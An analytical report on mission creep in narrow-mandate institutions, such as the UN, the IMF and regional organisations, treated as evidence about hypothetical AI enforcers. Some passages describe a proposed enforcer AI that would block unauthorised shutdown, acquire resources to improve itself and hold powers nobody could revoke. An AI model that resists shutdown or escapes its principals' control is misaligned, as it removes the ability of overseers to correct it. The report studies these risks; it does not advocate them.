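# Mission creep in narrow-mandate institutions as evidence about AI enforcers

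## What is a narrow AI enforcer, and why compare it with older institutions?

A narrow AI enforcer is a hypothetical AI system, or an agency that depends on one, with the power to enforce a short list of rules on states and other powerful actors and no authority over anything else. The rules typically ban invasions of other countries, weapons that could cause a global catastrophe, and the building of rival AI systems that could overpower the enforcer. No such system exists. Its proponents expect AI to eventually exceed human ability in nearly every field, a level they call artificial superintelligence (ASI), and they worry about what governments and terrorists might do around the time ASI arrives. They see a narrow enforcer as a way to get through that period without handing all of government to a machine.

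The idea is about twenty years old. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be one. Bostrom suggested that the machine might stay almost invisible in daily life and act as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, such as security.

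Some proposals would give the enforcer's role to an agency instead of an AI. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would deal with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. It could regulate AI without running on it, but inspectors who had to keep up with superintelligent systems would have an obvious reason to use AI. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines what happens when government agencies hand over to AI the decisions that officials now make by their own judgement. One danger it describes is a "despotic Leviathan", a state whose new capacity for surveillance and control outgrows society's ability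 to hold it in check.

The main example here is *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a blog post by a researcher who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea of a night-watchman state, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does little else. The post applies this idea to relations between countries. It imagines that the United States and China are racing towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), that war is a real possibility, and that the technical problem of alignment is more or less solved. The major powers then agree to build one ASI that all of them can verify. If the system saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy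 the weapons without injuring anyone. National governments would still handle one-off murders and other small crimes. The system would have other duties too, and the post includes a deliberately difficult procedure for amending them, but it calls the role "pretty limited" and says that, roughly speaking, the system "just keeps the peace".

The word "limited" is important to this argument. The author thinks a night watchman would leave humanity's long-term future open because it would have so little to decide. If its job were likely to grow, this reason would be weaker.

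Nobody has run such a system, so there is no direct evidence on whether its job would grow. The closest evidence is the record of human institutions that began with a narrow task. Proponents already make this kind of comparison. OpenAI cites the IAEA, and the night-watchman post cites the compromises behind the US Constitution and the courts that interpret American statutes. One commenter on the post thought the proposal was close in spirit to the United States acting as world policeman while trying to commit itself to respecting other nations' sovereignty. It seems fair to look at how such arrangements worked once they were running, as well as at how their founders got everyone to sign.

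### Mandate, principal, agent, scope and depth

Suppose the residents of an apartment building keep losing bicycles to thieves, and they hire a guard. They tell him to watch the bicycle room from ten at night until six in the morning, to ask anyone who enters for a key, and to call the police if there is trouble. Those instructions are his *mandate*: the task and powers that the residents have formally given him, with their limits. The residents are the *principal*, since they granted the mandate and can change it. The guard, who holds the mandate and carries it out, is the *agent*. (Computer scientists also use "agent" for software that acts on its own; "AI agent" will keep that sense apart.)

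A mandate can grow in *scope* or in *depth*. Its scope grows if the guard starts handling a wider range of problems, such as loud parties and badly parked cars. Its depth grows if he sticks to bicycles but uses more intrusive methods, such as putting a camera in the stairwell and searching people's bags. Growth in depth is easy to overlook because the guard can still truthfully say that he has only ever dealt with bicycles.

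AI makes depth harder to overlook, because a better enforcer can make the same rule much stricter in practice. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that human organisations have limited time and attention, so they detect and punish only some violations. AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale could bring "perfect enforcement", in which even the most minor infractions are penalised. Residents of a building might give the same instructions to a guard who dozes and a guard who never sleeps, but the second would catch many more violations.

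Political scientists use much the same vocabulary for international bodies. *Delegation and pooling* (Hooghe and Marks 2014) treats legal authority as circumscribed, meaning that rules specify who has authority over whom, and for what. It describes delegation as a conditional grant of authority by member states to an independent body. States delegate to keep their promises credible, to get information that governments might not otherwise share, and to reach decisions more easily. A peacekeeping ASI that rival powers set up by treaty would serve at least the first two of these purposes, which is a reason to see its relationship to those powers as delegation, even though it would be a new kind of agent.

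Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, add a condition that matters for AI. The grant of authority must be limited in time or scope, and the principal must be able to revoke it. To count as a principal, someone must be able both to appoint the agent and to dismiss it.

Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish *discretion* from *autonomy*, which people often confuse. Discretion is leeway that the principal deliberately writes into the job. "Keep the bicycles safe" gives the guard more of it than "check every key against this list". Autonomy is the room for independent action that remains once the principal's controls are in place. A guard with loose instructions and a resident watching him all night may have less autonomy than a guard with strict instructions whom nobody checks, so a tightly worded mandate doesn't by itself keep an agent under control. Their own example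 is the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could choose which sites to inspect and how to gather evidence, but who worked under constant pressure from the United States and other members of the Security Council to produce particular results.

Hawkins and colleagues use "slack" to mean independent action by an agent that the principal doesn't want. The agent may do too little work, or it may shift policy away from what the principal wants and towards its own preferences. But an institution's work can also grow without slack. Hawkins and colleagues describe three popular pictures of international organisations, which the bicycle guard can illustrate. Suppose he has started ticketing cars. He may be a busybody who has escaped the residents' control. The residents, pleased with his work, may have asked him to do it. Or one resident who hates the parked cars may have hijacked the arrangement by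 paying him on the side. The tickets look the same in every case, but the remedies differ, and replacing the guard with a more obedient one helps only if he caused the problem.

### The argument from history

People who doubt that an AI enforcer would stay narrow can put their case in four steps:

1. Institutions with narrow mandates have often ended up with wider ones.
2. The causes were general. They came from conditions that many enforcers face, and not just from the accidents of one treaty or the personality of one director.
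3. An AI enforcer would face those causes too.
4. So the mandate of an AI enforcer would probably widen.

This argument draws on experience and is not a proof. Its strength depends on how often institutions with narrow mandates have expanded beyond them, and on how similar AI enforcers are to those institutions.

The historical record can show how often institutions outgrow narrow mandates, provided the count includes the dull cases as well as the notorious ones. The cases considered here are the enforcement powers of the UN Security Council, IAEA safeguards, the European Union, central banks with a mandate for price stability, emergency and counter-terrorism powers, and identity databases. Counting them first requires a test for telling mission creep from legitimate adaptation. *Mandate expansion* is a neutral term for any growth in what an institution does or may do. It becomes *mission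 creep* when the people entitled to decide on it did not knowingly approve it, or when it goes beyond the original limits. *Legitimate adaptation* is change that serves the original purpose, or that those people openly approved. If the residents hold a meeting and vote to add the car park to the guard's rounds, his mandate has expanded, but the change is legitimate because they approved it openly.

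The claim that the causes were general is less obvious, and the argument depends heavily on it. If each institution grew for reasons peculiar to itself, we could learn little about the next one from a hundred examples. We can test the claim by asking whether those who grant a mandate or those who hold it drive its expansion, and which design features have kept mandates narrow. If an institution stayed narrow under the same pressures that widened others, those pressures can be resisted, and the designers of an AI enforcer might be able to copy whatever kept that institution narrow.

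The remaining step is to apply the record of human institutions to AI. That depends on which causes of expansion would still operate if the agent were an AI. We can then test the conclusion by comparing a written proposal, such as the night-watchman post, with the record.

The discussion under that post has a small example of how a general cause might work. One reader had independently arrived at a similar idea, a "Guardian AI", inspired by novels in which a powerful AI intervenes in human affairs only to stop people from creating other powerful, self-improving AIs. The reader thought it would probably need to prevent bioweapons too, and then widened the category to "self-replicating weapons" in general, because self-replicating nanotechnology might one day pose a similar danger. The reader wanted to stop there because general peacekeeping looked much harder. Each addition was sensible given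 the one before it, and none came from a bureaucrat's ambition. These additions aren't mission creep, since no institution exists yet and a designer may put anything on the list.

### Too gloomy a comparison, or too cheerful?

An obvious reply is that human officials have careers to advance and budgets to protect, which a bigger mandate tends to help with, and an AI has neither. Bostrom made a version of this point in 2005, when he wrote that it would be a mistake to assume that a singleton must share the familiar traits of large human bureaucracies, such as a tendency to expand their own powers. He thought that some possible singletons would have these traits and others might not. AI may also allow safeguards that human staff cannot offer. One reader of the night-watchman post observed that a human inspector who searches a building for bioweapons can't forget what else he saw there, whereas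 an AI inspector's operators could wipe its memory and release only its report on weapons. If this reply is right, it undercuts the third step of the argument, and the human record is too pessimistic a guide to how AI enforcers would behave.

How well the reply works depends on where the pressure to expand comes from. A machine without ambition wouldn't look for extra work as the busybody guard does, but residents could still keep finding new jobs for it, and its obedience may even make that problem worse. A second reader responded to the memory-wiping suggestion by arguing that a promise to search only for bioweapons is untrustworthy by default, and that even if it starts out true, the precedent will tempt people to use the searches for other things. The same reader allowed that a sufficiently transparent AI might reduce the problem. *Superintelligence and Law* raises a related worry, that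 AI-enabled enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to the humans who control the AI agents.

The AI might also have interests of its own. The system proposed in the night-watchman post would block unauthorised attempts to shut it down, and would perhaps be allowed to earn resources in the world economy to pay for its own improvement, which loosely resembles having a budget. The principal-agent framework applies whether or not the AI has such interests because, as Hawkins and colleagues stress, it makes no particular assumption about what an agent wants.

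The opposite objection is that the comparison is too optimistic, because an AI enforcer could be far harder to correct than any human institution. When a state goes wrong, other states may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and better-run neighbours may inspire reform. Bostrom noted that a bad singleton would lack these protections. He added that it might also be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge.

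Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the research organisation's longer paper *Persistent Path-Dependence*, sketches how people could deliberately set up a constitution to be enforced indefinitely. They would write the constitution and train an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with human-level ability across the board) to understand it and aim to enforce it. They would give the AGI the power to do so and store copies of it in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As its successors learned and changed, they would reload the original to check that the successors still held to their original goals. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two of the framers of the US Constitution, and treating their answers as decisive.

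If the checks worked, the enforcer would still be doing in a thousand years what its makers trained it to do, which is in one respect the reverse of mission creep. But the same checks would also preserve a badly drafted rule, or a loophole that let the enforcer's work grow. For Hawkins and colleagues, a principal must be able to revoke powers as well as grant them, so if nobody could take the enforcer's powers back, it would have no principal. An AI enforcer might therefore be less likely than a human bureaucracy to enlarge its own job, but much harder to rein in if the job grew anyway.

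## How can mission creep be told from legitimate adaptation?

The phrase "mission creep" comes from the American intervention in Somalia, and people argued from the start about whether it described what had happened there. In August 1992 the United States began flying food into the country, where drought and clan warfare had caused a famine, and that December it sent troops to protect the deliveries. The UN Secretary-General wanted those troops to disarm every faction. The American generals Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Joseph Hoar, whose command covered the region, made sure they didn't, according to *The Effort to Save Somalia* (Poole 2005), a history published by the Pentagon's Joint History Office.

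The mission grew anyway when a UN force took over in May 1993 with a wider brief, including political reconciliation and a national police force. Some American troops stayed on to support it. In June, militiamen loyal to the warlord Mohammed Farah Aideed killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers, and the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to arrest those responsible. By late August, a 440-strong American task force was in Mogadishu to hunt for Aideed. Eighteen US soldiers died in a battle there on 3 October, and President Clinton decided to withdraw American troops.

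The columnist Jim Hoagland had used the phrase in the Washington Post that April, before the hunt for Aideed began. By September the generals were using it too. Hoar told Powell that unless the UN changed its strategy or greatly improved its command, American forces would have to stay indefinitely, with a "potential for additional mission creep". Robert Gosende, who headed the US Liaison Office in Mogadishu, thought this was unfair, recalling that Washington had coordinated "every phrase, period and comma" of Resolution 814, the Security Council decision that set the wider mandate. Poole concludes that whether a step counted as mission creep depended on how people defined the mission at that moment.

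Gosende had a good point about Resolution 814, but the hunt for Aideed is a harder case. Officials consulted Powell about the wording of the resolution that authorised the arrests, yet he neither saw the final text nor knew that the White House had approved it. People with authority did approve the hunt, but in a hurry and with little thought about where it would lead. Formal approval is weak evidence that the people in charge understood what they were approving, which is why the definition of mission creep depends on whether approval was *knowing*. The Los Angeles Times article *Haiti Clashes Raise 'Mission Creep' Fear* (1994) similarly described mission creep as a kind of "unconscious expansion" of the troops' role. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops also includes imperceptible change in his definition of function creep, the equivalent term for data systems.

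Some people worried that American soldiers in Haiti were taking on police work. The Pentagon replied that this work was essential to the operation's success. International lawyers call this an implied powers argument and have debated its limits since the 1940s.

### Implied powers, speciality and subsequent practice

In September 1948, members of the militant group Lehi shot dead Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN wanted to claim compensation, but its Charter did not provide for claims against states. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, whether the UN could bring one anyway.

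In its 1949 *Reparation for Injuries* opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the UN could bring claims on behalf of its injured staff. It reasoned that member states had given the UN duties that required sending staff to dangerous places. Those staff couldn't be properly independent if they had to rely on their own governments for protection, so the UN had to be able to protect them itself. The power to bring claims on their behalf therefore followed "by necessary implication". Under this doctrine of *implied powers*, an organisation has the powers written in its treaty and any others essential to its duties.

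The doctrine is hard to avoid, because nobody can list in advance every small thing an institution will need to do. A guard told to check keys may surely ask who is supposed to have one. But the reach of implied powers depends on what they are inferred from. Judge Green Hackworth, who dissented from part of the opinion, thought they should flow only from powers the treaty expressly grants. They reach much further if they can also flow from an organisation's general purposes. If the guard were told to keep the bicycles safe, for example, that might imply a power to search people's bags.

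The Court went further in *Certain Expenses*, its 1962 opinion. The UN had sent peacekeepers to Suez and the Congo, and several members, including the Soviet Union and France, refused to pay for one or both operations because they considered them unlawful. The Court held, by nine votes to five, that the costs were proper UN expenses. It observed that no judge can strike down a UN decision the way some national courts can strike down a law, so each UN body must, at least at first, judge the extent of its own powers. The Court also said that when the UN does something appropriate for one of its stated purposes, it is presumed to have acted within its powers.

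One of those purposes is maintaining international peace and security, so the presumption is broad. The standard had also loosened, from what was "essential" in 1949 to what was "appropriate" in 1962, and objectors now had to show that the UN had gone too far. The Court said that the UN's powers had limits but gave little guidance on where those limits were.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused, by eleven votes to three, to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would be breaking international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court relied on the *principle of speciality*. States have general authority, but an international organisation has only the powers that serve the particular common interests its members entrusted to it. The WHO could study what nuclear weapons do to people, train doctors to treat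 the victims and campaign for prevention. But a nuclear explosion has the same effects on health whether or not it is legal, so legality lay outside the WHO's field. On the same day the Court took up a very similar question from the UN General Assembly, whose field does include disarmament.

The principle of speciality mostly limits which subjects an institution may take up, while implied powers mostly let it do more within those subjects. The WHO case was easy to decide partly because another body already had the job. Where no other body does, the principle limits an institution only as tightly as its speciality is defined. "Health" could cover housing, diet, poverty and war, and a skilled lawyer could connect any of them to the WHO's constitution.

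The remaining tool is *subsequent practice*. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about its meaning. The parties made the treaty, so if all of them have applied it in a certain way for decades, that is good evidence of what they take it to mean. For example, the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members for major decisions, which seems to mean that all five must vote in favour. The Council has long let these decisions pass when a permanent member abstains, and the ICJ accepted this in 1971 because the UN's members had generally accepted it.

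However, subsequent practice is a nearly circular test for mission creep. Suppose the guard starts ticketing cars. The first ticket is plainly outside his instructions, but if nobody complains, after five years he can cite the tickets themselves as an established practice that justifies ticketing. States saw this danger, and at the conference that finalised the Convention they deleted a draft article that would have allowed practice to modify a treaty. States can still use practice to interpret a treaty, though, and whether it amounts to a bold interpretation or an unacknowledged amendment is often a subjective judgement.

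In the WHO opinion, the Court refused to count the WHO's own request as practice that could widen its powers, partly because some members had opposed it. Members who dislike a new activity can therefore help stop it from widening an organisation's powers by objecting early and on the record. This works less well for members who haven't noticed the activity or who depend on the organisation for money.

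In *To Reform the World* (2017), the legal scholar Guy Fiti Sinclair examines international organisations that expanded their powers without formally amending their founding treaties. The International Labour Organization moved from setting labour standards to giving governments technical assistance. The UN, designed for collective security, took up peacekeeping and then, for a time, something close to executive rule. The World Bank moved from post-war reconstruction to development, and eventually to how countries govern themselves. Someone who looked only for treaty amendments would miss most of this change. Sinclair also argues that the expansion let these organisations reshape states on a broadly Western, liberal model. If he is right, steps that each looked like a technical adjustment added up to a political programme that no treaty contained.

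### Four questions

The definitions of mission creep and legitimate adaptation can also overlap. If the guard puts a camera in the stairwell without asking anyone, the camera serves the original purpose, which suggests adaptation, but the residents never approved it, which suggests creep. The working test below is this report's own. It borrows from the legal doctrines, but no court or treaty has adopted it.

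1. Did those entitled to change the mandate approve openly?
2. Is the purpose the same?
3. Can the change be reversed?
4. Did the safeguards grow with the power?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the change is legitimate, even if it later turns out to be a bad idea. Silence doesn't count as a yes, so the test is stricter than subsequent practice on this point. If the answer is no, or only partly yes, the other questions matter more. The guard's camera is tolerable initiative if it really is there for the bicycles, the residents can take it down, and they know who watches the footage. If any of those conditions fails, the camera is mission creep.

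The purpose question is the speciality principle in plainer words, and it has the same weakness, because a broad enough description of the purpose will fit anything. It helps to ask about the particular piece of work rather than its general topic. The last two questions are about how much trouble people will be in if they were wrong to allow a power. They have no real counterpart in the legal doctrines, which are about whether the power exists.

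### The IMF's climate and gender work

States set up the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1944 to oversee the international monetary system. It lends to countries in financial crisis and regularly reviews the economies of its 191 members, a practice it calls surveillance. It is a good test case because many of the people involved have written about whether it strayed from its mandate.

*The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, gives the fullest account. The Fund's legal mandate has not changed since 1978, but its Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries, has widened the Fund's work by interpreting that mandate. In 2007 the Board gave financial-sector policy the same status as exchange-rate, monetary and fiscal policy. Between 2018 and 2022 it approved strategies for five newer areas: governance, social spending,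 digital money, climate and gender.

The main justification for this newer work is that an issue may be "macrocritical", meaning roughly that it greatly affects a country's economic stability. Climate could clearly qualify, because a hurricane can destroy a small island's exports and leave it unable to pay for imports, which is the kind of crisis the IMF exists to deal with. The argument for gender takes more steps. If more women take paid work, the economy grows, and a larger economy can carry more debt.

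Chains like this can connect a mandate to almost any issue, because nearly every part of an economy has some macroeconomic relevance. In *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Liu quotes an Australian Treasury paper on this problem: "The challenge is knowing when to stop." Liu studied job postings and found that international organizations expand into new issues only when their most powerful member makes those issues a priority. A former senior IMF leader told Liu that the mandate had stayed the same while the definition of "macro-critical" kept changing.

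Once IMF staff decide that an issue is macrocritical, they are supposed to ask whether the Fund has the expertise to give advice and how relevant, severe and urgent the problem is. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office judged these filters a "relatively low hurdle". Its recommendations list questions that the rules had left open, including what time horizon staff should use. The choice of horizon could decide whether the Fund takes up an issue. For example, climate change threatens the stability of some economies over two years but may threaten most of them over fifty.

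Formally, the right people did approve openly. The Board held 20 informal and eight formal meetings on the five strategies, and the Evaluation Office found that the wider work was lawful and that members broadly agreed it was relevant. The Office belongs to the IMF, so its legal finding is no substitute for a court's, though it did criticise the Fund on other points. But the Managing Director, who runs the organisation, had started the process in every case. Most directors felt that the Managing Director and a few powerful members had largely driven the choices, and many said that it was hard to change course once the process was under way. Only a select group of directors knew about some changes to the proposals. The evaluators also found a small cause of growth in the agenda where the Managing Director sets out the Fund's priorities. It was updated so often that there was an incentive to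 bring up new areas just to avoid repetition.

Whether work fits an institution's purpose depends on the particular piece of work. In *Remarks at the Center for Global Development on the IMF*, delivered in September 2023, Jay Shambaugh, the US Treasury's under secretary for international affairs, tried to draw the line. He wanted the IMF to help countries cut distorting energy subsidies, and he supported its lending for climate risks that strained a country's external payments. But he said that the IMF "should not be experts on climate issues" and should leave that to the World Bank and others. This is close to the ICJ's reasoning about the WHO, in that another institution's responsibilities help define the limits of the mandate. Liu cites the speech as an example of American officials accusing the Fund of mission creep, but Shambaugh never used the phrase, and he praised the IMF for having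 adapted "time and time again".

One of his successors, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, was blunter. In April 2025 he accused the Fund of mission creep and said that it devoted "disproportionate time and resources" to climate change, gender and social issues, as Axios reported in *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025). The evaluation gives his claim some support, since the Board and staff had worried that the expanding scope was affecting the quality of surveillance. It also shows that his claim is hard to check, because the IMF's time-recording system could not systematically track which policy areas staff worked on. Neither Bessent nor the Fund could say exactly what share of its effort went to climate or gender.

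The Fund's safeguards did not keep pace with its new work. Directors approved new work without knowing what the existing work cost, and they discussed the annual risk report only after endorsing individual strategies. Because the overall budget stayed mostly flat, the Fund had to scale down some strategies it had already published. The weak safeguards did limited damage because most of the new work was advice, which governments could ignore. The same neglect would be much more serious in an institution that used force.

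Until 2025 the record on reversibility looked poor. The Evaluation Office noted that the Fund had never declared any of the newer areas no longer macrocritical and had begun work on others, including artificial intelligence. In June 2024 the Board broadly accepted the evaluation's criticisms. The IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024) reports that some directors preferred to handle the strategic questions through a forthcoming review of surveillance. That review was still going on when the Atlantic Council published *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice*, some time after the spring meetings of 2026.

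American pressure worked faster. The day after Bessent's speech, the IMF's Managing Director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that the Fund would incorporate his concerns because it was a membership organisation and would do what its members wanted. She added that it had no climate experts as such (Business Recorder, *IMF will incorporate US concerns in its policies, Georgieva says*). Bessent was still pressing the Fund to drop its climate policies in April 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans*). By that October the IMF had decided to fold its climate and gender units into a broader economic policy department and to remove certain issues from its work programme, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions*, which adds that the Treasury welcomed the decision.

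So the growth was at least partly reversible, though the principal as a whole didn't necessarily decide to reverse it. The United States has about 16 per cent of the votes, and major decisions need 85 per cent, so it has an effective veto. GZERO Media also mentions reports that other members felt pressure to "self-censor" and avoid talking about climate. The topic hasn't vanished, since a statement from the IMF's steering committee that same month still listed extreme weather among the pressures on policymakers, as The Straits Times reported in *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks*. But if one member can get its way by pressuring the staff, a mandate can shrink without open approval, just as it can grow without it.

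The IMF's climate and gender work looks more like badly managed adaptation than mission creep. The members' representatives knew about the work and voted for it, and at least some of it was relevant to economic stability. Bessent's stronger complaint was that the IMF was doing too much, which can be true even if it had permission for all of it.

### The case for letting mandates change

The best defence of the IMF is that it would have become useless if it had stuck to its original job. It was founded to look after a system of fixed exchange rates, which collapsed in the early 1970s. The Center for Global Development, the think tank that hosted Shambaugh, made the general point in the title of its reply to Bessent, *For the Bretton Woods Institutions, "Staying True" Cannot Mean Standing Still*.

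Even the critics rely on past adaptations. According to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), Bessent praised the IMF in October 2026 for "getting back to basics" and listed financial-sector surveillance among its core responsibilities. But financial-sector policy became one of the Fund's top concerns only in 2007. In the same April 2026 statement that attacked the World Bank's focus on climate, he asked the Bank to finance more critical minerals projects, as Fitzgerald noted, partly because the United States wanted to depend less on China. Financing mines may well be good development policy, but "core mission" can easily come to mean whatever the most powerful member currently wants.

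An AI enforcer would face the same difficulty, since a fixed list of banned weapons would miss any dangerous weapon invented later. The defence shows that mandates need some way to change, but not that the agent should change them itself. The obvious alternative is formal amendment. Amending the IMF's treaty generally takes three-fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the votes, and reinterpreting a word like "stability" was much easier for the Board. The night-watchman proposal's difficult amendment procedure would protect the text of the mandate, but it might also encourage change through reinterpretation, which is harder to see.

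## How often do institutions outgrow their mandates?

The IMF's climate work produced speeches, an official evaluation and years of press coverage, but there is much less to write about an organisation that sets only railway standards for fifty years. Sinclair's history, for example, covers organisations that expanded, so it can explain how expansion happens but not how common it is.

Published case studies can overstate how often institutions outgrow their mandates, because expansion attracts more attention than stability. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 out of 100 narrow-mandate institutions expand. If scholars and journalists write about 80 per cent of those that expand and 10 per cent of those that don't, they will produce 24 studies of expansion and 7 of stability. Someone who reads all 31 will find that 77 per cent of the institutions outgrew their mandates, when the true figure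 is 30 per cent. Reading more of this literature won't help, because the missing cases aren't in it. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the institutions first and then checking what happened to each.

### Task-specific and general-purpose organisations

*A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) follows 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010, using a dataset called the Measure of International Authority. It uses legal, financial and organisational evidence to count how many of 25 policy fields each organisation actually worked in each year.

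They divide the organisations into two types according to their founding agreements. A *task-specific* organisation's agreement names a particular problem, such as regulating whaling. A *general-purpose* organisation's agreement leaves the final aim open, like the European Union's promise of "an ever closer union". Between their founding and 2010, the general-purpose organisations added an average of 6.2 policy fields, while the task-specific ones added about one.

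General-purpose organisations add 0.185 fields a year, or one every five or six years, while task-specific organisations add 0.022, or one every 45 years. The EU is the extreme case, growing from 4 fields to 24, according to Hooghe, Lenz and Marks's *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"* (2019). An earlier paper from the same group, *Patterns of international organization* (Lenz, Bezuijen and colleagues, 2014), found systematic differences in how the two types develop, using data on 72 organisations over the same period.

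These numbers are evidence against the claim that narrow mandates nearly always widen, but they don't show that narrow mandates are safe. An average of one added field could mean that almost every task-specific organisation added one, or that most added none while a few added several.

### Open and closed contracts

In *Discovering cooperation*, Lenz, Ceka and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for why the founding agreement matters so much, and test it on 41 regional organisations between 1950 and 2019. They distinguish *closed contracts*, which fix a specific goal, from *open contracts*, which leave future tasks undecided.

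The opening example compares two trade agreements from the early 1990s. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) had a closed contract, and its institutions hardly changed in thirty years. Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, had an open one. Its members changed its institutions eight times, adding a secretariat, a permanent tribunal and a parliament, among other things, and each change gave more authority to independent bodies.

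The proposed mechanism has two stages. First, work in one field exposes problems in neighbouring fields, which members can take up under an open contract without renegotiating the mandate. Second, as the work gets more complicated, members need independent bodies to set agendas, gather information and settle disputes. Someone still has to want the extra work, and in Liu's data on 234 organisations that is the most powerful member.

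The results fit this account. Organisations founded on open contracts gained an average of 8.1 policy fields, while those founded on closed contracts gained 3.1. Delegation to independent bodies rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 under open contracts and by 0.07 under closed ones. Delegation seldom fell, and Lenz and colleagues counted only 22 declines in 1,888 yearly observations. But ten of the 41 organisations showed little or no change in delegation over their whole lives. In organisations made up mostly of democracies, wider policy work also stopped leading to more delegation once the organisation attracted a lot of public protest.

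One objection is that founders who want an organisation to grow will write an open contract, so any later growth may be due mostly to their intentions rather than to the contract. Lenz and colleagues try to address this by looking at whether the founding members shared a colonial past or had once belonged to the same state. Such ties make an open contract more likely, and nobody created them to influence a later organisation. If these ties affect growth *only* through the contract, they can be used to isolate the contract's effect.

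That "only" is doubtful. The online appendix to the 2019 book, which has three of the same authors, treats historical ties as a sign of community between peoples, and it argues that community widens an organisation's work directly as well as through the contract. If so, part of the apparent effect of open contracts is due to the kind of states that sign them. Rival powers that copied NAFTA's style of drafting could then get less protection against mission creep than the averages suggest. But rivals also have little community to push them towards further cooperation, so their enforcer might stay narrow anyway.

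Sixteen of the 41 organisations started with a closed contract, and three of those later switched to an open one. One of the three was the Intergovernmental Authority on Development in East Africa, which Hooghe and colleagues trace to pressure from donors in the 1980s for a body to coordinate drought and famine relief. If its members openly agreed to the switch, it was legitimate adaptation. But the dataset records mandate expansion without recording whether the members knew what they were approving, so it can't be used to distinguish legitimate adaptation from mission creep or to calculate a rate of mission creep.

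### Growth that the counts miss

Counting policy fields measures scope but not depth, so the bicycle guard's camera and bag searches would score zero. This weakness is especially serious for narrow institutions, because much of their growth is likely to happen inside the one field they already have. The IMF's move into financial-sector policy, for example, might not count as a new field. The delegation score doesn't capture depth either, because it is based on formal rules about who decides, which can stay the same while inspections become far more intrusive.

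Informal growth is also easy to miss. *International organizations and climate change adaptation* (Kural, Dellmuth and Gustafsson, 2021) examines 697 annual reports from 1990 to 2017 for signs of it. The reports came from 30 organisations whose founding texts don't include climate change, among them NATO, the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. The study found 2,146 climate adaptation activities. Some were funds or new departments, and others were just statements or conferences.

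This method has the opposite fault, because it can count a speech as an activity and annual reports are written partly to make an organisation look useful. Kural and colleagues also picked fields where climate adaptation was relevant, and they warn against generalising from their sample. Still, their count shows how much work can build up on a subject the founders never mentioned.

The answer also changes if we look at one subject at a time. *Health policy competencies in regional organizations* covers 76 regional bodies from 1945 to 2015. Twenty-seven had powers over health policy from the start. Twenty-four of the other 49, about half, acquired them later, in one case after 53 years. But 37 of the 51 bodies that ended up with health powers, nearly three-quarters, never altered them afterwards. How often mandates change therefore depends on whether we count bodies that gained health powers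 or bodies that altered the ones they had.

### The first wave of COVID-19

Yearly averages can make growth look smoother than it is. Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, examined what 75 major organisations did between March and June 2020, when nearly all faced the same shock. The shared shock makes this a useful test, because the organisations were not chosen for having grown.

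Of the 75 organisations, 22 did nothing or only issued statements. Another 35 kept to their existing tools or field. The Universal Postal Union, for instance, shared expertise and ran small projects such as delivering protective equipment to UN field operations. The other 18, or 24 per cent, took on new tasks or created new instruments. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe began providing humanitarian aid, and the EU agreed to borrow jointly for a recovery fund. Fewer than 18 widened their scope, because this group includes the IMF, which created new short-term lending but, in Debre and Dijkstra's judgement, stayed within its existing field.

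General-purpose organisations were again more likely to expand, and so were those with larger staffs. Working in a badly affected field such as health, trade or border control made no significant difference. Debre and Dijkstra conclude that a shock can give nearly any organisation an opportunity to expand. They also suggest that staff can advance new work without formal authority to set the agenda, and that member states may legalise it later.

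The evidence comes from the organisations' own websites, so the advantage of a large staff may partly reflect better websites. It also stops in June 2020, too early to show which changes lasted. At least one power did become law. *To tier or not to tier* describes how the amended International Health Regulations now include the WHO's power to declare a pandemic emergency. After the H1N1 influenza pandemic, by contrast, a backlash led to reforms that restrained the WHO.

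A quarter of organisations did something new within four months, which is much faster than one new field every 45 years. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a new lending line or database is a much smaller step than a new policy field. But they suggest that a long quiet record is weak evidence of what an institution will do in its first real emergency.

### Organisations that die or go idle

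A dataset that starts with a list of institutions still depends on how the list was chosen. The Measure of International Authority includes only organisations with a permanent staff of at least 30 and a decision-making body that meets every year. Kural and colleagues note that one standard list has 533 international organisations, so the 76 in the book are a small and unusually important minority, and many bodies that never became important are missing.

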